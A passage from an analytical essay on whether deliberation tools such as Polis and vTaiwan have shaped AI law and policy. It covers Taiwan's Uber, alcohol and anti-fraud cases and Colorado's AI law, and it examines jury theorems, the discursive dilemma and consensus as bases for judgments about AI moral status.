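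The companies also choose which questions to ask. In their exercises, they asked how chatbots and agents should behave, which takes for granted that they will keep building them. Austin (2026), in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, complains that a few executives and officials are making high-stakes decisions about AI in private, and cites a poll in which 63% of Americans favoured a pause in AI development and data centre construction to allow time for safeguards. Landemore (2026), in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, wants a citizens' assembly, independent of AI companies and national governments, to decide how fast development should go.

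Huang and colleagues acknowledge a version of this problem, saying that their work doesn't address public input into a company's governance and could do harm if it distracted people from that. A consultation on how a chatbot should behave could make a company look democratic while its executives keep control of every decision that affects its profits or power. None of these exercises measured whether it increased people's trust in the company, so it isn't known how much legitimacy the companies have gained.

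There are good arguments against automatically adopting the results of these exercises. It would be hard to justify letting 1,002 Americans, chosen partly for their familiarity with AI, set the rules for users in other countries. Binding votes would also give outsiders a much stronger reason to manipulate the outcome. But these arguments don't justify letting the company ignore the results without explanation.

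Abiri would move the decision to public institutions, perhaps with citizens helping to write constitutions that developers must use. That could be difficult in the United States. Frazier (2026) argues in *Who Writes the AI Constitution?* that regulating the contents of these constitutions runs into the First Amendment's protection of free speech.

Companies could give up some control without waiting for a law. Before a consultation opens, a company could let an outside body choose the questions and promise that, by a fixed date, it will either adopt each proposal that passes an agreed threshold or publish its reasons for refusing. Participants could then check whether the final wording matched what they meant. OpenAI came closest to this by discussing proposals it had turned down, but it made the decisions internally and didn't consult the participants again.

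## Have governments changed law or policy because of these tools?

Taiwan's government has changed its rules after consultations that used Polis, although popular accounts exaggerate how often. Governments elsewhere have tried deliberation tools, but there is little clear evidence that any law or policy would have been different without them.

### How to recognise uptake

Suppose a Polis conversation ends with broad support for making AI developers publish their tests for signs of distress in AI systems. This recommendation shows only what participants wanted. If the ministry responsible publishes a reply, that also shows that officials considered the idea. If a clause on publishing tests then appears in a draft law, the text has changed, but this isn't uptake if the ministry had already planned the clause or copied it from another country. To rule that out, someone would have to compare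 drafts from before and after the deliberation, or find out what officials would otherwise have done.

Specific recommendations are easier to trace into law than vague ones. A recommendation that "AI should be safe" is compatible with almost any AI law, so a match proves little. If participants ask developers to publish results within 60 days and the law contains the same deadline, coincidence is less likely. Comparing drafts can also reveal a clause that a ministry dropped because participants objected, a change that the final law would not show.

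### The Uber consultation, step by step

vTaiwan grew out of the Sunflower Movement of 2014. MIT Technology Review's *The simple but ingenious system Taiwan uses to crowdsource its laws* (2018) describes how the government invited activists to create a platform for communicating with young people. Volunteers from g0v, a civic technology community, built vTaiwan, where citizens, experts and politicians discuss proposed laws online and in person. The Uber case went through four steps:

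1. In August 2015, participants began voting on Polis. Within days, the group opposed to Uber was about twice as large as the group in favour.
2. Members of both groups wrote new statements that they hoped the other side would accept. Seven won almost universal approval.
3. Audrey Tang took the seven statements into face-to-face talks with Uber, taxi drivers and experts.
4. The government adopted new regulations along similar lines.

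The consultation's starting date comes from the Computational Democracy Project's *vTaiwan*. Gelauff dates the consultation to 2018, but that is the year of a study of the case, also titled *vTaiwan*, by Hsiao, Lin, Tang and colleagues. MIT Technology Review gives no date for the regulations, but they must predate its August 2018 article.

This is good evidence that the consultation influenced the rules, but not that it determined them. Nesta, a British innovation foundation, credits vTaiwan with the "ratification of several items", so the government may not have accepted everything. Taiwan would probably have regulated Uber anyway, since taxi drivers there fiercely opposed the company. The consultation more likely affected what the rules said. One of the seven statements, that the government should set up a fair regulatory regime, would fit almost any outcome. Another, that drivers should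 be allowed to join several fleets and platforms, is specific enough to trace through successive drafts.

There is stronger evidence that consultation made a difference in a second case, on selling alcohol online. Taiwan's finance ministry had decided to legalise such sales about four years before the consultation, but talks with merchants and groups worried about children had not produced an agreement. In March 2016, about 450 people began discussing the problem on vTaiwan. They recommended limiting sales to a few platforms and distributors, requiring payment by credit card, and having buyers collect their orders from convenience stores. By late April, the government had put these ideas into a draft bill and sent it to parliament. After years of deadlock, the same bill would probably not have appeared that spring without the consultation.

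The consultation changed the bill's text, but the bill never became law. A new government took office that year and withdrew all bills awaiting approval, so the rules on what people could legally sell stayed the same.

### Where the 80% figure comes from

Admirers of vTaiwan often repeat that 80% of its 26 issues led to government action. MIT Technology Review traced the figure to vTaiwan's own website, which in August 2018 listed 26 cases and claimed that 80% had resulted in "decisive government action". A passage quoted in *vTaiwan shows how democracy can be helped by technology* makes a weaker claim, with 20 of more than 26 topics "contributing to decisive government action". Twenty out of 26 is 77%, and the percentage is lower if there were more topics.

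"Decisive government action" may include steps short of passing a law. If sending a bill to parliament counts, the alcohol consultation was a success. The figure also covers the whole vTaiwan process, in which Polis was one of several tools, so we can't tell from it how often a Polis result changed law or policy.

The choice of topics probably raised the percentage as well. The government can refuse to discuss an issue on vTaiwan, as Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Trailblazers of Digital Participation* points out. Suppose citizens proposed 100 topics, officials agreed to discuss 26, and the government acted on 20 of those. It would have acted on 77% of the topics discussed but only 20% of those proposed.

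Later accounts have made the claim stronger. Yang and Bachmann (2025), in *Bridging Voting and Deliberation with Algorithms*, write that vTaiwan "contributed to 26 pieces of legislation", which counts every topic as a law. Tang gives a much lower count in a transcript published by the Ministry of Digital Affairs, saying that vTaiwan "passed half a dozen laws", along with regulations such as those for Uber. Six laws from 26 topics would be about 23%, which is respectable for a volunteer project but far below 80%.

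### How vTaiwan lost momentum

By 2018, politicians who knew vTaiwan well were describing its weaknesses. Karen Yu, a legislator from the ruling party, told MIT Technology Review that it was "not a huge priority" for the government and had come "close to death" at times. Jason Hsu, an opposition legislator who had helped create vTaiwan, called it "a tiger without teeth" because the government didn't have to act on the results.

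In a January 2020 conversation on archive.tw (2020), Tang said that most of the activity had moved to processes outside vTaiwan, including "sandboxes", which let companies try out new financial services or self-driving vehicles under special rules. Tang saw these processes as offshoots of vTaiwan, so its influence may have outlasted its own consultations. vTaiwan's volunteers were still meeting every week.

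In March 2024, volunteers in a g0v (2024) chat discussed how a draft of *Plurality*, a book Tang co-wrote, described their work. The draft called the consultations generally successful, but also mentioned that they took intensive effort and that the government was not required to respond. Participation may also have slowed. MIT Technology Review put the number of participants at 200,000 in 2018, and Yang and Bachmann still put it at "over 200,000" in 2025, though the figure may not have been updated.

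The Computational Democracy Project says that a government unit runs vTaiwan and that officials from the relevant agencies must take part, but MIT Technology Review reports that g0v ran it. Neither arrangement would require the government to adopt a recommendation.

Unlike vTaiwan, the newer government-run platform Join requires agencies that agree to take part to respond point by point to any petition with more than 5,000 signatures. They must explain what they accept or reject, but this doesn't guarantee a new law. In one case, more than 10,000 people voted on a proposal to cane drunk drivers and other offenders. Participants eventually agreed on measures to prevent the crimes, and by August 2018 the proposals under consideration for legislation included alcohol locks for cars.

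vTaiwan has since turned to AI. In December 2024, it held a workshop with the organisation that manages Taiwan's internet addresses, to gather ideas for a planned basic law on AI. Yang and Bachmann report that 104 people voted on Polis beforehand and 44 attended the workshop. The participants voted on five divisive statements, discussed them and voted again on a scale from −2 to +2. Average support for government action to stop AI from reinforcing stereotypes rose from −0.17 to 0.69. Support for making AI companies disclose their algorithms and data fell from −0.03 to −0.34.

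The study measured whether opinions changed, but not whether the planned law did. The workshop participants were self-selected, and nobody recorded their ages or occupations, so a ministry would have good reason not to treat the 44 votes as public opinion.

### Taiwan's 2024 assembly and the law on scam advertisements

There is a stronger case that a larger Taiwanese exercise influenced AI policy. On 23 March 2024, 447 people met online in groups of about ten to discuss how large platforms should use AI to protect the accuracy of information. According to the Ministry of Digital Affairs' *Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity*, the organisers sent 200,000 text messages to random numbers and drew a sample stratified by age, gender and region from the 1,760 valid replies.

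Tang calls the participants "statistically the same as the wider polity". But they differed in education, since 88% had a college degree. Fewer than 1% of the people who got a text replied, so participants may also have been unusually interested in the subject.

Participants answered the same questions before and after the discussion:

| Proposal | Support afterwards | Change in points |
|---|---|---|
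| The government should heavily fine platforms whose misuse of AI harms information integrity | 85.5% | −4.4 |
| The government should suspend AI systems that break the standards until someone has reviewed and corrected them | 83.5% | −6.9 |
| Platforms should use new technology to detect AI-generated content | about 89% | +2.6 |
| Platforms should disclose the algorithms they use to analyse content and data | 55.6% | −27.5 |

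The fall in support for disclosing algorithms is notable because opinion at the vTaiwan workshop moved in the same direction nine months later. A government that consulted people only before they had discussed the issue would have overestimated how firmly they wanted disclosure.

Tang claims that three of the assembly participants' ideas survived the final vote and became law, and that the new rules on advertisements came "only two months" after the assembly. Tang also says that deepfake investment scams fell by more than 94% in 2025.

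The dates support a weaker version of the claim. The Cabinet approved an anti-fraud package on 9 May, about seven weeks after the assembly (Focus Taiwan, *Cabinet proposes making major online platforms liable for fraudulent content*, 2024). The package required advertising platforms to help identify, report and remove fraudulent content or risk heavy fines or suspension. Parliament passed the Fraud Prevention Act on 12 July (Tseng and Yang, *The Fraud Prevention Act and the Communications Security and Surveillance Act Amendments*), and it took effect on 31 July (Ministry of Digital Affairs, 2024). "Two months" therefore fits the Cabinet's bill, but the law passed nearly four months after the assembly.

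The law explicitly gives the government oversight of advertising platforms, as Winkler Partners' *Online Advertising Platforms’ Anti-Fraud Liability in Taiwan* explains. The Ministry of Digital Affairs has used it to fine Meta NT$50,000 for each of two Facebook advertisements that didn't disclose who had commissioned and paid for them. The total, roughly US$3,000, was trivial for Meta.

It is much less certain that the law came from the assembly. The ministry's report on the assembly says only that the findings correspond to the Cabinet's draft. None of the survey questions it lists is about platforms' liability for advertisements. The idea could have come up in the group discussions instead, and participants supported fines and suspensions, which resemble the bill's penalties.

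The government was also acting against online fraud well before the assembly met:

- Parliament had raised the maximum sentence for fraud using deepfakes to seven years in May 2023, as Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan amends criminal law to curb fraud using deepfakes* (2023) reported.
- The Cabinet had approved a revised anti-fraud plan in June 2023, the Executive Yuan's *新世代打擊詐欺策略行動綱領 1.5 版* (2023).
- Facebook had agreed in 2019 to verify the identity of political advertisers in Taiwan. In another transcript from the Ministry of Digital Affairs, Tang describes a plan to extend this to all advertisements.

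*政府防制電信網路詐欺之對策與檢討*, a report by Taiwan's government watchdog, the Control Yuan, places the 2024 package in this longer series of plans and amendments. It also shows that telecom and online fraud cases reached a record of more than 20,000 in 2023, which would have put pressure on any government to act.

The assembly probably showed the government that the public would support a law it was already moving towards, and may have influenced some of the details. Evidence of public support would be useful because platforms could otherwise have argued that the public didn't want such rules. A draft of the bill from before 23 March would help show whether the assembly did more than this.

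The 94% fall does not show that the tools influenced the law, because a law can work well whoever thought of it. It is also unclear how much of the fall the law caused. According to the Ministry of Digital Affairs (2026), Meta removed 10.9 million scam advertisements in Taiwan between March 2024 and mid-July 2026, a period that began before the law existed. Many of these may not have been deepfake investment scams, and an advertisement that Meta removes quickly may do little harm. But the number suggests that scammers are still trying, even if Tang is right that one type of scam is "all but solved".

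### Colorado's AI law

Stanford's October 2025 deliberative poll on the Colorado AI Act seemed well timed, because legislators still had to decide what to do with the law. They had failed to agree on amendments that year and had postponed the law from February to June 2026 (Consumer Finance Monitor, *Colorado Rewrites Its Landmark AI Law*, 2026).

Colorado's legislators replaced the Colorado AI Act before it took effect. Governor Jared Polis, whose name is unrelated to the Polis software, signed the new law, SB 26-189, on 14 May 2026. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a lawsuit by the AI company xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026). The new law focuses on telling people when automated tools materially influence important decisions about them, and on their rights in such cases.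 EPIC, a privacy campaign group, complains in *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026) that legislators removed many important safety and testing requirements.

Lawyers who followed the rewrite don't cite the poll as a cause. Levi and Ghaemmaghami (2026), in *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Its AI Act*, attribute the rewrite to complaints from the federal government and industry. Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation* describes several years of negotiation between people who wanted more regulation and people worried about its costs. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab doesn't claim any effect on the law in its summary either.

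The poll still has some value. *Citizens' Assemblies in AI Governance* (Frazier, 2026) notes that demand for AI regulation has surged but that ordinary polls give only a broad idea of how people would judge particular proposals. A deliberative poll can give legislators more detail. But only 52 of this poll's participants lived in Colorado, and there is no sign that anyone with power over the law had promised to respond to them.

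### Other governments and the United Nations

Gelauff lists local or national governments in Finland, Germany, the Netherlands, Britain and the United States that have used Polis or its offshoots. Austria went further than most by connecting Polis to a citizens' assembly. In 2022, more than 5,000 people took part in five Polis conversations, which provided input for a national climate assembly that met over six weekends. But this input came early in the process, and law or policy would change only if the government acted on the assembly's own recommendations.

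*Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Citizen Participation* examines 50 uses of AI in citizen participation from 22 countries. The paper is by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, and the Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German foundation. According to the foundation's *Artificial intelligence can strengthen citizen participation* (2026), the most common uses are analysing large numbers of comments, answering citizens' questions and translating. The foundation highlights Finland, where more than 18,000 people took part in a Polis consultation in 2024, and Cambridge in England, where an AI tool roughly halved the time needed to analyse responses. These are real benefits, but they don't guarantee that governments will act on what citizens say.

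American examples raise the same problem, because Weinberg doesn't identify a decision that changed as a result of either of the two consultations described. Weinberg reports that the first topic for Engaged California was rebuilding after the 2025 Los Angeles fires, and that Fort Collins, Colorado, used AI to analyse more than 4,000 long responses about a disputed land-use issue. Weinberg offers both as evidence that AI can handle large consultations. Weinberg also writes that a consultation of over 100,000 people contributed to the Bletchley Declaration, which governments signed at Britain's 2023 summit on AI safety. Unless a passage of the declaration can be traced to the consultation, there is little reason to count this as uptake.

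Structured deliberation doesn't appear to have influenced California's SB 53 or New York's RAISE Act, two state laws on the safety of the most advanced AI models. California's legislators drew on a report by experts the governor had convened.

At the United Nations, the Citizens' Track on AI is still campaigning to make community assemblies and global citizen deliberation central to international AI governance. Its supporters include the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, and the Global Citizens' Assembly. The campaign launched a white paper in July 2026, around the time of events in Geneva, and published recommendations on 31 July for the next UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance. In September, it held workshops to design a toolkit for community assemblies. The campaign's proposals would count as uptake only if the UN adopted them and then acted on what an assembly said.

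### What the successful cases share

The cases with the most evidence of influence had someone in government who was ready to use the result, a fairly narrow question, and good timing:

| Case | Who could use the result | Question | Timing | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uber, 2015 | Officials who were willing to change the rules | How to regulate ride-hailing | The rules were still in dispute | New regulations |
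| Online alcohol sales, 2016 | The finance ministry, which wanted a bill | How to keep alcohol from children | Weeks before a change of government | A draft bill, later withdrawn |
| AI and information integrity, 2024 | The ministry that ran the assembly | How platforms should use AI | Weeks before the Cabinet approved a bill | A law, but the assembly's role is unclear |
| Colorado AI Act, 2025 | Nobody had publicly committed to it | What an existing law should require | Months before the rewrite | No known effect |

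The alcohol case shows why timing matters. The ministry wanted the participants' help, and they answered its question precisely, but the bill still failed when the government changed.

Four cases are too few to prove that these conditions cause success, and commitment makes success harder to demonstrate. A minister who already wants to regulate scam advertisements is more likely both to hold an assembly on them and to pass a law afterwards, so the assembly will look influential even if it changed nothing. The most convincing evidence would be a government giving up something it wanted because participants objected.

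Narrow questions also have a drawback. vTaiwan did best on digital business, where few people had fixed opinions and most of those affected were comfortable online. C.L. Kao, one of g0v's founders, argued that the government should have tried it on pensions and labour reform, which matter to far more people. Kao also warned that if a government ignores the results, people may accuse it of "openwashing", or pretending to be transparent.

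Governments could make it much easier to check whether they acted on a deliberation's recommendations. A ministry could publish its current draft before the deliberation opens, then afterwards list which clauses it changed in response to each recommendation. Weinberg suggests using AI, with independent auditors, to match recommendations to later decisions and record which ones officials discarded. A person could do this for seven statements about Uber in an afternoon, but software would help with thousands of comments. The software would still need a draft from before the deliberation to compare with the final law.

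## Does agreement show that an answer is right?

Companies and governments have mostly acted on statements that participants agreed on. Agreement makes a rule easier to adopt. It is also evidence that the rule is good, but only if participants tend to be right about such questions and don't all make the same mistakes.

### Why a majority can beat its members

In 1785, the French mathematician and philosopher Condorcet showed when a majority is more reliable than one person. His jury theorem concerns a question with one right and one wrong answer. Suppose everyone has the same chance p of being right, p is above one half, and one person's success or failure gives no information about anyone else's. The chance that the majority is right then rises towards 100% as the group grows. For an odd number of people n, it is

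P(majority right) = Σ C(n, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over every k above n/2

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k people from n.

If three people are each right 60% of the time, the chance that all three are right is 0.6³ = 21.6%, and the chance that exactly two are right is 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 43.2%. The majority is therefore right 64.8% of the time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Jury Theorems* gives the group size at which this figure passes 80%:

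| Each person is right | People needed |
|---|---|
| 60% of the time | 17 |
| 55% | 71 |
| 51% | 1,771 |
| 50.5% | 7,083 |

The median Polis conversation has about 332 people. Condorcet's formula gives the majority in a group that size a 97% chance of being right if each person has a 55% chance, but only a 64% chance if each person has a 51% chance.

When people are usually wrong, the same arithmetic makes a majority vote less reliable than a single person. If each person is right only 45% of the time, the majority in a group of 71 is wrong more than 80% of the time, and larger groups are wrong even more often.

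### Shared sources and shared mistakes

Secret voting stops people from copying each other's votes, but it doesn't make their judgments independent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that people who rely on the same evidence or learned the same concepts tend to be right or wrong together.

Suppose everyone in a deliberation about chatbots reads the same briefing, which has a 70% chance of being sound. Each participant is right 80% of the time after a sound briefing and 20% of the time after a misleading one. One person is then right 62% of the time, a majority of three about 66%, and a majority of a thousand about 70%. Adding more participants can't raise this figure, because a large majority is right only when the briefing is sound. Someone who put 62% into Condorcet's formula would wrongly predict that a majority of a thousand is almost certain to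 be right.

Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) write that the assumption of independence is "notoriously violated". They prove a replacement theorem in which large groups can be wrong but still do better than small ones. The problem with assuming independence applies to Polis too, since participants may all have read the same news stories.

When people discuss a question, they share sources, which makes their judgments less independent but can also make each person more accurate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that the gain in accuracy usually outweighs the loss of independence, but warns that groups also spread misleading evidence and follow bad opinion leaders. The number of people who agree after a discussion is therefore a poor measure of the evidence. It is more useful to know how many separate sources they relied on and whether anyone checked them.

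A group can also be accurate overall and fail in the cases that matter most. Suppose one AI system in a hundred is conscious, and everyone always answers "not conscious". They are right 99% of the time, but they miss every conscious system. Adding more people who think the same way wouldn't help.

### Does the theorem apply to moral questions?

The jury theorem applies only if a right answer exists before the group votes. Some philosophers doubt that moral questions have one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that the theorem doesn't require moral facts that are independent of human beings. If a society already has shared moral standards, a group could be right or wrong about what those standards imply. But if the right answer is whatever the group decides, its agreement can't be evidence that the answer is right, because the group couldn't have been wrong.

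A vaguely worded question, such as whether AI welfare should be a priority, has no single right answer whatever the truth about morality.

The harder problem is showing that people are right more than half the time, because there are no agreed correct answers about moral status to check their judgments against. Large majorities have been badly wrong about who counts morally, as in societies that accepted slavery, and many of the people who held those views benefited from them. People who own or use AI systems also share an interest in the answer. The theorem may apply to moral questions in principle, but agreement that chatbots lack moral status is weak evidence unless there is an independent reason to trust the people who agree.

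### When majorities contradict themselves

A group of careful reasoners can reach a set of majority views that nobody could consistently hold. Suppose Ana, Ben and Carla judge a new AI system. A sentient being can have good or bad experiences, such as pleasure or pain.

| | Sentience is enough for moral status | This system is sentient | This system has moral status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | yes | no | no |
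| Ben | no | yes | no |
| Carla | yes | yes | yes |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Each person's answers are consistent. Ana thinks the system feels nothing, and Ben thinks feeling isn't enough. But a majority accepts each premise, and a majority also rejects the conclusion that follows from them.

Two of three judges may find that a contract was valid, and two that the defendant's conduct would breach such a contract, but if only one judge accepts both points, only that judge finds the defendant liable. Legal scholars had found this problem in courts with several judges, and List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, call it the discursive dilemma.

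A group can even accept every premise by majority vote while unanimously rejecting the conclusion. List and Pettit imagine three workers deciding whether to give up a pay rise to buy a safety device. They agree to do so only if the danger is serious, the device works and the loss of pay is bearable. Each worker rejects a different one of these claims, so every claim wins by two votes to one, yet all three oppose the purchase.

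An argument map showing votes on the premises would therefore suggest that the AI system has moral status, while a poll on the conclusion alone would show a two-to-one majority against it. Both would report the votes accurately, so a company that wanted a particular answer could get it by choosing the format. Polis could display all three majorities without flagging the contradiction because, as Grossi notes, it treats statements as independent.

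Whether to trust the votes on the premises or the vote on the conclusion depends on which participants can judge better. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, there is reason to rely on the votes on the premises if participants understand those better. That is plausible for sentience, since specialists can at least examine the system. But someone who is sure that the system lacks moral status could just as reasonably conclude that one of the premises is false. A convener should publish the votes on all three statements and ask participants to explain the conflict.

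List and Pettit leave degrees of confidence aside, but the chains of probabilities that people use for AI risk have a similar problem. Suppose Ana gives two premises probabilities of 90% and 10%, and Ben gives them 10% and 90%. Each multiplies the two and gets 9% for the conclusion. If a convener first averages their probabilities for each premise, both premises get 50% and the conclusion gets 25%, almost three times what either person believes.

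### Why no voting rule fixes this

Replacing majority voting with another rule wouldn't remove the problem. List and Pettit proved that, when statements are logically connected, no method of combining yes-or-no judgments can do all of the following:

- work for every possible combination of views, as long as each person's own views are complete and consistent
- give everyone equal weight
- treat every statement alike, looking only at people's judgments of that statement
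- always produce group views that are complete and consistent, and that include whatever follows from them.

A group has to give something up to avoid contradictions. It could let a chairperson settle them, which gives one person more influence. It could also vote only on the premises and accept the conclusions that follow, though people may disagree about which statements are the premises.

The group could also accept a statement only when a very large majority supports it. With k statements, requiring more than (k − 1)/k of the voters rules out contradictions. That means more than two-thirds for three statements and more than 95% for 20. But with this rule, the group often reaches no view at all. In the example, none of the three majorities would be large enough.

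Discussion can also make majorities consistent if it changes people's views so that they can stand in a single line where, for every statement, all those who accept it are on one side and all those who reject it are on the other. With an odd number of people, the majority's views then match those of the person in the middle. List and Pettit point out that people don't have to agree for this to work. Ana, Ben and Carla can't form such a line with the views they hold.

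### Agreement about nothing much

A consistent set of popular statements can still be useless, because finding some agreement is normal. In Gelauff's data, 81.7% of the statements drew more agreement than disagreement. At that rate, a conversation with 128 statements would typically have about 105 that more people accepted than rejected.

Agreement also varies with who wrote the statement. Among statements with at least seven votes from others, 84.2% of those written by participants won majority agreement, compared with 70.1% of the convener's opening statements. Participants may write what they expect others to accept, and Polis's usual way of choosing which statement to show next favours popular ones. Some people also tend to agree with any statement a survey shows them. A convener can test for this by showing some participants a statement and others its opposite. The agreement means very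 little if most people in each group accept the version they see.

*Probably Approximately Consensus* proposes giving more weight to subjects that come up often. Agreement on whether companies should release their models openly, which people often argue about, would then count for more than agreement that most progress on AI has historically come from academia.

The method places possible statements on a line, such as one from rapid progress to strict precaution, and assumes that each person approves one unbroken stretch of it. A statement's net agreement is the number of people who approve it minus the number who don't. The method multiplies each statement's net agreement by how often its subject comes up, then looks for the stretch of the line with the highest total.

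Suppose all ten participants accept the claim about academia, for a net agreement of 10. Only 2% of contributions concern it, so it adds 10 × 0.02 = 0.2. Eight participants accept that developers should publish their tests and two don't, for a net agreement of 6. If 30% of contributions concern this claim, it adds 6 × 0.3 = 1.8, nine times as much as the unanimous one.

In simulations, the researchers could usually find the best stretch with just over 30 well-chosen questions per person, even when there were 100,000 possible statements. People typically cast about that many votes on Polis. But the voters were simulated, and real opinions about AI may not fit on one line.

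Frequency is also an imperfect measure of importance. An organised group could make its favourite subject look important by submitting many statements about it, and a serious problem that nobody has noticed would not appear at all. Asking participants directly how much each issue matters would help with organised groups, but not with unnoticed problems.

### Should a deliberation aim at consensus?

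One argument for consensus, which Dryzek and Niemeyer trace to Jean-Jacques Rousseau, is about freedom rather than truth. People who must obey a collective decision remain free if they all want that decision. On this view, a rule for AI developers that everyone accepts is legitimate even if nobody can prove it is correct.

The political theorist Chantal Mouffe rejects this ideal. She calls the pursuit of a universal rational consensus "the real threat to democracy", in a passage quoted by Dryzek and Niemeyer, because it can hide coercion behind appeals to reason. In *Deliberative Democracy or Agonistic Pluralism* (2000), she also doubted how strong the apparent consensus on liberal democracy was and how long it would last. Electra's *Agonistic Democracy and Populism* describes her alternative, in which some views can't be reconciled and opponents should keep fighting, but as adversaries rather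 than enemies.

If a company announces that participants in a consultation about AI agreed that tests should be published, readers may never learn that some wanted to ban the technology and others wanted no rules. The political theorist Iris Marion Young makes the related objection that appeals to the common good often favour the powerful and push aside the particular complaints of people with less power.

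But open conflict also needs some agreement. Dryzek and Niemeyer point out that Mouffe wants opponents to accept each other's positions as legitimate and to challenge differences that keep some people subordinate. Somebody has to decide which positions are legitimate and which differences to challenge. Governments also have to make decisions while the conflict continues.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein describes a less ambitious form of consensus, the incompletely theorized agreement, in which people agree on what to do in a particular case without agreeing on the principles behind it. The people who wanted to keep the Australian rainforest track for different reasons had such an agreement, and the AI policies that Bales and Gabriel hope deliberation can find could rest on similar ones.

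The philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre similarly noticed that ethicists who disagree about fundamental principles often agree about practical cases. As with religious toleration, Dryzek and Niemeyer reply that most of these ethicists are liberals, so people who are more deeply divided may not agree in the same way. That possibility is a good reason for caution about global rules on AI moral status.

Dryzek and Niemeyer propose meta-consensus, in which people keep disagreeing but accept the other side's values or beliefs as legitimate. Their hardest case is a dialogue on HIV policy in Colorado among 60 to 70 people, including gay activists, people with AIDS and fundamentalist Christians who had campaigned against gay rights. One side saw HIV as a public health issue and the other as a moral one.

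After many meetings, the activists and the Christians agreed in writing that prevention had to suit communities with different moral views. The plan included moral education in schools, which the activists still disliked, and sexually explicit material for gay men, which the Christians still disliked. The two sides didn't come to approve of each other, and the Christians still opposed legal protection for gay people. But both had wanted from the start to reduce deaths, and people who disagree about whether an AI system can be harmed may share no such aim.

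Aiming for meta-consensus doesn't force people into a bland compromise. Before 12 citizens deliberated about the rainforest track, no option was the first choice of more than four of them. By the end, seven wanted the most restrictive option, which was to close the track.

Meta-consensus can still be mistaken. Dryzek and Niemeyer accept that it has to exclude some positions, such as Nazi values and crackpot science. But if everyone in a group considers AI suffering too absurd to discuss, their agreement on the limits of debate may exclude a view that turns out to be true.

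### Those who can't take part

A group can also agree on something that harms people outside it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes versions of the jury theorem in which people vote for what they think is best for themselves, and the majority still chooses what is best for the group. This result covers only the people who vote. Suppose a policy benefits three people alive now and harms five who will live later. The three could all vote for it and be right about their own interests, even though it would harm most of the people it affects.

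One proposal is to appoint an official to speak for future people. Wales created a Future Generations Commissioner under a 2015 law. The commissioner can review the work of public bodies and make recommendations, but can't overrule them. Another proposal is to ask participants to imagine being those future people. In the Japanese town of Yahaba, researchers had some residents discuss local plans as though they were living in 2060. This can draw attention to downsides that people usually ignore, but the participants are still guessing what people in 2060 will want.

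Some of those guesses are safe, since future people will presumably want to be alive and healthy. Representing AI systems is harder because people disagree about whether they have any interests. Ana might find giving a chatbot a representative as strange as giving one to a calculator. Even Carla may not know whether switching a system off harms it, or whether it matters if a copy keeps running.

Training shapes an AI system's answers, so a developer could influence what its system says when asked how the developer should treat it. Counting AI systems as voters would be worse than asking them, because a company could create a million copies of one model. The copies would probably share the same mistakes, so their agreement would provide little more evidence than one copy's answer.

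A more modest option is an advocate who can speak but not vote. The advocate would argue that the system might be harmed, and the convener would have to publish a reply. Ana could accept this without conceding that the system feels anything. The advocate should be independent of the developer and of any group campaigning for AI rights.

Advocates can represent absent parties better on an argument map than on Polis. An objection on a map can stand however few people support it, so an advocate can add one on behalf of someone absent. On Polis, an advocate could write seed statements, but only the people present would vote on them. Adding simulated votes for future people or AI systems wouldn't solve this, because the convener would have to choose how many to add, and that number could decide the result.
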